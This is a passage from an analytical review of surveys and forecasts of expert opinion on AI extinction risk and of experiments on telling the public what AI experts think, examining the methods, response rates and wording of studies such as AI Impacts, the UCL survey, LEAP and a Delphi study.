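(The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and those for 2024 from Portfolio, which gives 2059 for HLMI in 2022.)

According to Portfolio, the authors don't know why the two dates are so far apart, although differences in the definitions and questions may explain part of the gap. Some respondents may have imagined a job centred on a human, such as a priest or a judge, and thought about whether society would accept a machine in the role. A journalist can quote either 2042 or 2098 from the same survey, depending on whether they want AI to sound imminent or remote.

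The wording of the question clearly affects how soon researchers expect AI, but both dates moved earlier in each round, so researchers expect it sooner than they used to under either wording.

### The forecasting record

Nobody can yet check a forecast about extinction or HLMI, and researchers who build AI have no track record of predicting either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes this point and notes that earlier forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were asked. In the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. But it is now within the range that earlier forecasters favoured, which is a reason for some caution.

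The size of the revisions is more troubling. The forecast for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in a single year, during which ChatGPT was released. Researchers had good reason to change their minds, but the forecast was not very well grounded if one product could change it so much.

Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues (2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*) resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey and found that they now expected several near-term milestones sooner than before. This suggests that the respondents had come to see some of their first forecasts as too slow, though the revised forecasts could also be wrong.

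In 2023, respondents forecast when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. Their combined forecasts gave at least a 50 percent chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, and to download and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents can probably do both already. That is consistent with the forecasts, which allowed for success before 2028, but two of the 39 tasks are too few to show whether researchers' forecasts are generally too early or too late. Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of the milestone forecasts with what happened, though it would be well worth doing now that the 2016 forecasts are ten years old.

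Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing careful risk analysis, and the survey didn't require them to justify their answers. Grace largely accepts this. She describes the forecasts as rough estimates and thinks they are a better reason to do further analysis than to act on the exact numbers. She defends collecting them partly because they disprove the claim, which people had often made, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She also argues that governments have to guess about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology, so they may as well know what researchers guess.

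The first argument rests on much weaker assumptions about the survey than the second. Showing that many AI researchers take the risk seriously requires only that they reported their opinions honestly and that the sample wasn't wildly biased. A government could justify using 5 or 10 percent in a cost-benefit analysis only if the researchers were good at estimating such probabilities, and there is no evidence that they are.

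## Other measures of expert opinion on AI risk

The AI Impacts surveys ask machine-learning researchers how likely AI is to cause extinction or something close to it. Other teams have asked researchers what worries them most, whether they agree with a statement, or how likely a much smaller disaster is. Some have surveyed other groups, such as professional forecasters, specialists in AI risk, or leaders of organizations that work to reduce it. The best-known results from these other teams range from 3 to 78 percent, but most of them measure different things.

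### What worries researchers most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 percent of the answers mentioned existential risk, which the team defined as catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent).

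The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers since 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share their work, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. This list probably included many people missed by AI Impacts, which invites only authors from six leading venues. The final dataset had 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which included an answer to the open question.

O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed are only 4.3 percent of the people invited. AI Impacts, whose 2023 survey had a response rate of 15 percent, criticised the UCL survey for its low rate and for not reporting any attempt to reduce or measure the bias from people who didn't reply. The UCL team acknowledged that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond.

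The 3.4 percent figure for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories, with up to three for each answer, and categories this fine make each worry look rare. Existential risk was separate from "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), "advanced AI" (2.0 percent), unspecified "safety" fears (1.6 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent). Adding the five gives at most 12 percent, since some answers may be in more than one category. Most researchers still named something else, but 12 percent would be slightly more than the share for malicious use. The team's main coder similarly noted in Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that a larger group had worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

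O'Donovan and colleagues describe their result as a corrective to AI safety research's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The result is good evidence of which risks researchers think of first, but it doesn't show that 97 percent of them dismiss existential risk. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could easily name misinformation as their main worry, because it is already happening. The UCL result is therefore compatible with the medians of 5 and 10 percent in the AI Impacts surveys.

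The UCL team chose not to ask for probabilities. They objected that AI Impacts treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future, and that its questions hide how diverse and uncertain researchers' views are. The UCL team's open question has the advantage of not suggesting extinction to respondents, but it can't measure how seriously they take a danger they didn't mention.

The same researchers were mostly optimistic. Eighty-seven percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. Even so, only 1.4 percent of answers to the open question said that nothing about AI was worrying. The first report on the survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), adds that researchers thought it more important for society to debate the risks than the benefits.

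About half of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey did not define the term, which usually means AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. Five percent of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. The second group was much more likely to worry about hype.

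Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found a similar mixture of hope and concern. About 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, twice the share who had a mainly positive view. O'Donovan and colleagues describe this survey as more robust than earlier ones.

### Agreeing that catastrophe deserves concern

Severin Field asked AI experts directly about catastrophe in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In the detailed results, 77 percent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", although the abstract gives 78 percent.

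The statement that 77 percent agreed with is easy to accept, because it doesn't define "catastrophic" or say how likely a catastrophe is. In the same survey, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20 percent of respondents must have agreed with both. These views are consistent, since a person can think that others exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to pay attention to it. The survey also found that 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Quoting only the 77 percent would make the profession seem much more alarmed than these other results suggest.

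The sample was small, and about one in eleven respondents worked on AI safety. Field recruited most of these safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that funded his research. Including them doesn't explain the result, because even if all of them agreed with the statement, about 75 percent of the other respondents would have agreed too. The greater weakness is that nine in ten of the people he invited did not reply.

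Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. In the detailed results, 21 percent of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had *only* heard of it. The remaining 16 percent knew a little about it, so at least 37 percent had heard of it. The abstract mistakenly says that only 21 percent had.

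People who knew less about these ideas also tended to be less worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was weak (−0.23), so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The correlation could also arise because people who find the subject unconvincing don't read about it. The same doubt applies to climate surveys, where specialists agree more than other scientists do.

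Field's survey included a small test of his explanation. Each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about powerful technology, and then rated the statements again. Their ratings barely changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, because a short text teaches little and only 87 people got past this part of the survey.

### Forecasts of smaller and larger disasters

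The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Respondents most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

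Fifty deaths is a low threshold compared with extinction, and a single transport accident could kill that many people. The institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers.

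| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same experts gave a 62 percent chance of a smaller kind of AI disaster by 2050 and a 1 to 5 percent chance of a larger kind. The headline "experts expect an AI disaster" would therefore be true only of the smaller kind.

The Forecasting Research Institute has some evidence on how well domain experts and superforecasters predict developments in AI. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites a 2025 paper which found that both groups had underestimated progress on three standard tests of AI systems. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 predictions from a 2022 contest with 169 participants and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate by mid-2025.

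If AI keeps improving faster than the panel expects, the right-hand column of the table becomes more relevant. But the panel could underestimate test scores without underestimating harm, because people may also adapt or build safeguards faster than expected. Equal accuracy over three years also gives little reason to trust one group's forecasts for 2100 more than the other's.

An early LEAP survey also included a confusing question. It asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, including a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, according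 to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### A Delphi study of risk specialists

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to senior colleagues. Repeating the questions can also remove disagreements that arise only because experts understood a term differently.

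A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland used this method to compare 24 risks from AI, including loss of privacy, cyberattacks and systems that pursue the wrong goals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds held between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round. After the first round, participants saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with the reasons for them.

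For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. If governments and companies took no further precautions, experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With precautions the team called pragmatic and cost-effective, that figure fell to 12 percent, but the average for every risk remained at least 5 percent.

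These numbers are high compared with LEAP's. The LEAP panel's answers imply a chance of roughly 15 percent that AI will kill 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi study gives a higher probability that a single category of risk will reach a threshold of a million deaths by 2030. This is partly because the Delphi threshold also covers political and other intangible harms, and the harm doesn't have to come from a single event. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. They also reported averages, while LEAP reported medians.

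The choice of experts probably matters too. Anyone could apply through a public form, and participants needed either two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these experts may be more worried than AI experts in general, and may be most worried about the risks they specialise in. Participants also saw one another's ratings before giving their final answers, so those answers are not independent.

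The study did find considerable agreement that developers of general-purpose AI should take the lead in addressing most risks. Experts also gave governments and regulators high responsibility. They disagreed much more about the probability of catastrophe, especially for dangerous capabilities and misaligned AI, where there are no past cases to guide estimates. The team set no standard for consensus on those probabilities, so it would be wrong to quote the 10 percent threshold as something the experts agreed on.

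All the experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 percent, and only 21.6 percent chose dangerous capabilities. Nearly four fifths of these risk specialists therefore left out the category that raters thought most likely to lead to catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat the 3.4 percent in the UCL survey as a measure of how many researchers think existential risk is real.

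### The most worried group

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, polled people due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent.

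The poll is useful for finding out what this community thinks, but it can't represent AI experts in general, because people who consider the risk negligible rarely build a career on reducing it. The organisers acknowledged this, and one critic added that the invitations favoured people who already shared a particular set of ideas about AI.

Even in this group, answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent. Some of that spread may come from how respondents interpreted the word "disempowerment". One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose control, which they thought might not be a bad outcome.

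The group's spending priorities didn't follow directly from its fears. Seventy-three percent wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, but respondents leaned slightly, on average, towards spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over. The question was about changes to current spending, so someone could consider an AI takeover the greatest danger and still think that additional money would be more useful for other problems.

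### Statements and open letters

A signed statement is a different kind of evidence because it records only the people who agreed to sign. In May 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the best-known researchers in the field signed it. The statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both sign it.

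A statement from October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Some prominent AI scientists signed, as did public figures with no background in the subject, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of expert opinion. A researcher who fears superintelligence but thinks a ban would be unworkable also had good reason not to sign. The statement did not explain how to measure the scientific consensus it required for lifting the ban.

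In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They may know about systems that outsiders haven't seen, and supporting slower development could cost them money or damage their careers. Signing is therefore fairly strong evidence of sincere concern. Those risks could also deter concerned employees from signing, so not signing is weak evidence that an employee isn't concerned.

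A signed statement shows only the minimum number of people willing to endorse it publicly. If 500 researchers signed, the response rate would be 83 percent if organisers had asked 600 people, but 2.5 percent if they had asked 20,000. Readers can't tell which is closer without knowing how many people saw the statement and declined. Climate petitions have the same defect. Even a count of refusals would need careful interpretation, because some people who decline agree with the statement but never sign anything, or dislike the organisation behind it.

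Lists of signatories also leave out experts who disagree with the statement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who considers it effectively zero. A statement of concern that Yampolskiy could sign would not record LeCun's opinion.

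An advantage of signed statements over anonymous surveys is that anyone can check who signed and what they have worked on. Like the AI Impacts surveys, the 2023 statement disproves the claim that nobody in the field worries about extinction, but it can't show whether most people in the field do.

### Comparing the results

The table sets out what each group answered, with the latest AI Impacts result for comparison.

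| Source | Population | Proposition or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, fourth survey | 1,580 authors at leading AI venues | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 3,718 authors of AI papers | The one thing about AI that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | 111 AI experts | Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
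| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts | Probability by 2050 of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Median 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts | Probability by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI risk | Probability by 2030 of catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
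| Summit poll | 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| 2023 statement | People who chose to sign | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | No percentage possible |

Most of these sources support the weak claim that AI could cause severe harm and that preventing this harm is worth working on. Field's respondents mostly agreed with a similar claim, and 72 percent of those in the latest AI Impacts survey wanted more research on AI safety. The UCL survey is consistent with the claim but doesn't test it. Agreement is highest on the weakest claim, as it is for climate change.

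The sources disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, whether those outcomes should take priority, and when AGI will arrive. The median safety leader at the summit gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives this century. However, the summit poll defined AGI as AI that could automate more than 90 percent of jobs, while LEAP set a demanding standard for every mainly non-physical occupation.

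Some of the spread comes from who answered. On LEAP's question about a smaller disaster, experts gave a probability nearly twice the public's. The summit's median for extinction or disempowerment was two and a half times the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, although the two questions differed slightly. In Field's survey, safety researchers mostly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and people in industry leaned slightly towards agreeing.

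Choosing people from opposite ends of the debate produces far larger gaps. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 such people. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other after discussing their reasons, so the gap was not simply due to unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments.

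Outside such hand-picked groups, estimates can depend more on the question asked than on who answers it. Estimates differed by a factor of two or three between the public and experts, and between ordinary AI researchers and safety leaders. When the same experts considered a disaster that kills 50 people and one that kills a tenth of humanity, their estimates differed by a factor of between 12 and 62, depending on how fast they assumed AI would progress.

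## Experiments on telling the public what AI experts think

Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on telling people that climate scientists agree, but hardly anyone has done the same for AI. The only AI experiments based on the gateway belief model were about AI's benefits. Researchers don't seem to have run a full-scale experiment on telling people how many experts see a serious risk of extinction, or how likely a typical expert thinks extinction is. The closest test is an informal poll, in which hearing the experts' figure seems to have lowered people's own estimates of the risk.

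### A consensus message about benefits

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments by researchers at three American universities. Consensus messages indirectly increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. The messages raised perceived consensus, which was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope.

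As in the climate experiments, the evidence for the later links consists of correlated changes. An indirect effect also does not necessarily mean that support detectably increased overall.

The message affected support more through beliefs about AI among people who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, while hope mattered more among people who were confident that they could.

A message about danger might not work the same way. Hope is a plausible reason to support research that promises something good, but a campaign about extinction would have to give people bad news and then win their support for restrictions. The benefits message could also raise perceived consensus only because participants had initially underestimated it, and people may not underestimate expert agreement about AI's dangers.

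### A poll that quoted the experts' figure

Katja Grace and Nathan Young compiled arguments that AI threatens humanity and tested them on Americans in what they called a "small and scrappy poll". AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four rounds with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one of eleven texts, and then estimated it again.

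One of the texts appealed to expert opinion. The published version, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, says that the median members of several expert groups often give extinction or similar disempowerment a substantial probability, such as 0.4 to 5 percent. (A reader who commented on the poll quoted the figure as 5 percent.)

This text did worst of the eleven at raising estimates, worse even than the control text, which argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Grace found this interesting because people who worry about extinction often cite expert opinion in public.

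Participants' starting estimates probably explain much of the poor result. Before reading anything, the median participant put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 11 percent, and the mean estimate was 24 percent. As readers pointed out in the comments, someone who starts at 11 percent and learns that experts say 5 percent has a reason to lower their estimate. The result may therefore mean that participants believed the experts, and it doesn't show that they ignored them.

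The poll is too small to rank the texts reliably. About 45 people read each text in the main round, where 20 percent of all participants raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and the rest gave the same answer twice. For a typical text, that is about nine people raising their estimates and seven lowering them, so a handful of different answers could have changed the ranking. People also gave much lower starting estimates when they chose from a set of ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider.

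In a first round of 40 people, each text came with counterarguments, and three times as many participants lowered their estimates as raised them. After Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. A public campaign could not keep counterarguments from its audience. Opponents would surely use the list's counterargument to the appeal to experts, which is that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting.

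### A majority of 65 percent

Climate messages report near-unanimity among scientists, which surveys of AI experts don't show. An American online experiment on nuclear power gives some idea of how people respond when told of a smaller majority. Of its 1,634 participants, 687 estimated what percentage of scientists support expanding nuclear energy, read that the answer was 65 percent, and estimated again. The others did the same for supporters of one of the two main political parties.

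Estimates of scientists' support rose about 9 points more than estimates of party support. So a message can raise perceived agreement even if a third of the experts disagree, as long as people had guessed a lower figure than the message gives. But the 9 points are only a rough estimate of the effect, because every participant read some message and the comparison is between people who answered different questions.

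Contrary to what was expected, the later steps of the mediation analysis showed that people whose estimates rose more reported less trust and interest in science and less favourable attitudes to nuclear power. The researchers suggested that people may feel bad when they discover a gap in their knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the people who guessed lowest had the most room to raise their estimates, and they may have guessed low because they already disliked nuclear power. The researchers measured attitudes only after the message, so they could not tell whether it had caused the dislike or the dislike was already there.

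Messages about the participant's own party led to lower estimates. The researchers likened this to a backfire, but anyone who had overestimated their party's support would lower their estimate after reading the true figure.

### Messages about danger

Better evidence exists on messages that describe AI's dangers without isolating what experts think. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

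The headlines about catastrophe made people more likely to think that AI could cause one. The effect on a five-point scale was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to roughly one person in four moving up by one point. The effect on a ten-point version of the question was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

The experiments also tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, a concern similar to the complaint that climate consensus messages crowd out other debates. They found no consistent sign that it does. In one experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after correction. The larger third experiment found a small difference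 in the opposite direction. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

A message's content may matter more than its source. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans messages about AI's environmental effects. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and negative ones raised it, but whether the source was a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

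Longer arguments may change people's views more, although the evidence is weak. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people at a Harvard event in March 2026, which consisted of about an hour of talk, discussion and questions based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. Of these, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it in the same range.

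The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median, which the abstract reports, rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. People who knew little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

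The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no control group. The speaker, Nate Soares, and the moderator are the paper's two authors. Some attendees may have felt that a higher answer was expected, even though the survey was anonymous. The event also tested arguments about AI, so it provides little evidence about the effect of quoting what experts believe.

Raising someone's estimate of a danger does not necessarily get them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper is an advocacy source, since two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation and it openly argues for building public demand for AI policy. Its result is still useful because campaigners worried about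 extinction would presumably have preferred to find that messages about extinction work.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They credit the 1983 film *The Day After* with changing opinion and policy on nuclear war, and explain this exception by saying that many viewers remembered the Second World War. That may be right, but the message test can't confirm it because the test compared themes, not the psychological reasons for people's reactions.

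The paper is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi, because people can read a headline and decide that catastrophe is more possible than they had thought without doing anything about it.

### Whether the public underestimates the experts

A consensus message can raise perceived agreement only among people who underestimate it. For AI, the experts are often *less* worried than the public.

Pew Research Center (2025) compared AI experts with American adults in general, and *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports more figures from the same study. Elsey and Moss (2023) provide the nearest comparison for extinction in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*. They polled 2,407 American adults a few months before AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey of researchers. The table also includes the Forecasting Research Institute's question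 about a smaller disaster.

| Question | Experts | Public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% | Pew Research Center |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 47% | 11% | Pew Research Center |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 15% | 51% | *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction (median) | 5% | 15% | AI Impacts; Elsey and Moss |
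| Chance by 2050 of an AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion (median) | 62% | 35% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The public estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, while the researchers' question had no deadline and also included severe disempowerment. The researchers' broader question should have led to higher estimates, but their median was a third of the public's.

Other comparisons had similar results. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that American voters considered existential risks from AI more likely than experts did. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts about 71 possible effects of AI. The experts thought these effects more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. When judging an effect's overall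 value, the public gave its risks half as much weight as its benefits, and the experts gave them a third as much.

The exception in the table shows that the direction of the gap between experts and the public depends on the question. Telling people that experts expect a disaster with at least 50 deaths could raise concern, while telling them the median estimate for extinction could lower it.

The public's estimates of extinction risk are also unreliable. In an earlier poll by Elsey and Moss that offered verbal answers, about two thirds of Americans said extinction from AI was "not at all likely". Asked for a percentage, the same population gave a median of 15 percent, although the most common answer was around 1 percent and 13 percent of people said zero. Someone who says 15 percent may mean little more than "it could happen". Most adults also said they worried about AI only a little or not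 at all.

People may already accept the weakest claim. In a poll by Elsey and Moss, 59 percent of adults agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26 percent disagreed. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters a month later, 70 percent agreed. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 percent did.

All these comparisons are between the public's own views and the experts', so they don't measure a consensus gap. No poll seems to have asked what the public believes experts think about AI's dangers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15 percent might imagine that most researchers put it at 50, or that they all consider it science fiction. Pollsters could ask people to estimate what percentage of AI researchers give extinction at least a 10 percent chance.

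### If the public is more worried than the experts

Suppose everyone who hears an expert figure moves a quarter of the way towards it. With the starting estimates from Elsey and Moss, a figure of 5 percent would lower the public's median from 15 to 12.5 percent and the mean from 26 to about 21. But it would raise estimates that started below 5 percent. Someone at 1 percent would go up to 2, while someone at 50 would come down to about 39. People's estimates would end up closer together, and whether that helped a campaign would depend on whom it needed to persuade.

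The choice of statistic could reverse the effect on the typical person. If the message gave the mean of about 18 percent from the latest AI Impacts survey, the public's median estimate would rise slightly, from 15 to nearly 16 percent, while the public's mean would fall to 24 percent.

Telling people what share of researchers are worried might avoid pulling them towards a low probability. About half of the researchers in that survey gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. That share would sound high to someone who thought only a few eccentrics were worried, but low to someone who had seen famous scientists sign the 2023 statement and assumed that nearly everyone in the field agreed with them.

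The effect of telling people what experts think also depends on how they see the experts. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans view AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubt AI scientists' prudence. A listener who thinks AI researchers are careless might think their 5 percent estimate is too low and become more worried. The paper also found that views of AI science are less politicised than views of climate science, so partisan resistance might be weaker.

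Although the experts are relatively optimistic, similar shares of experts and the public want more control and regulation of AI, according to Pew findings reported in the Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Telling people about this agreement need not make them more afraid. It would tell them something new only if they wrongly assume that experts oppose regulation, and pollsters don't seem to have asked about that either.

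## Whether AI expert surveys can or should serve as the 97 percent figure did

Campaigners hoped the 97 percent figure would convince people of the threat and, according to Scientific American, get them to call their legislators. Using an AI figure the same way would be honest only if expert agreement were good evidence about the danger. Experts sometimes agree because they know something, but they can also do so because they share a bias, an interest or an opponent.

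### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher Boaz Miller asks in *When is consensus knowledge based?* when someone who can't check a claim may believe it because the experts agree on it. He argues that knowledge must be the best explanation of their agreement. Other explanations include luck, a shared error that the experts have little chance of noticing, and a decision to agree publicly whether or not the claim is true.

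Miller gives historical examples of the last two. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers, and they resisted evidence that bacteria were to blame. Several unrelated factors happened to favor the acid theory. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they would from a single course of antibiotics. In 1956, leading American geneticists produced a consensus report that hid major disagreements among them about safe levels of radiation. They feared that physicists would take over the subject if geneticists looked divided, and they doubted that the public could handle uncertainty.

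To rule out such explanations, Miller sets three conditions:

1. **Shared standards.** The experts mean the same thing by the claim and accept the same methods and standards of evidence.
2. **Varied evidence.** Different lines of evidence appear to support the claim, and the group isn't ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
3. **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in background, interests and funding.

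The third condition matters even when the evidence looks good. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study. Anyone who then learned that tobacco companies had helped fund every study would have good reason to stop trusting the consensus.

All three conditions are matters of degree, and none requires unanimity. If 100 people each have a 95 percent chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all 100 accept it is about 0.6 percent, but the chance that at least 90 do is nearly 99 percent. A claim that fails the conditions may still be true, but the agreement itself gives an outsider no extra reason to believe it.

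### Applying the conditions

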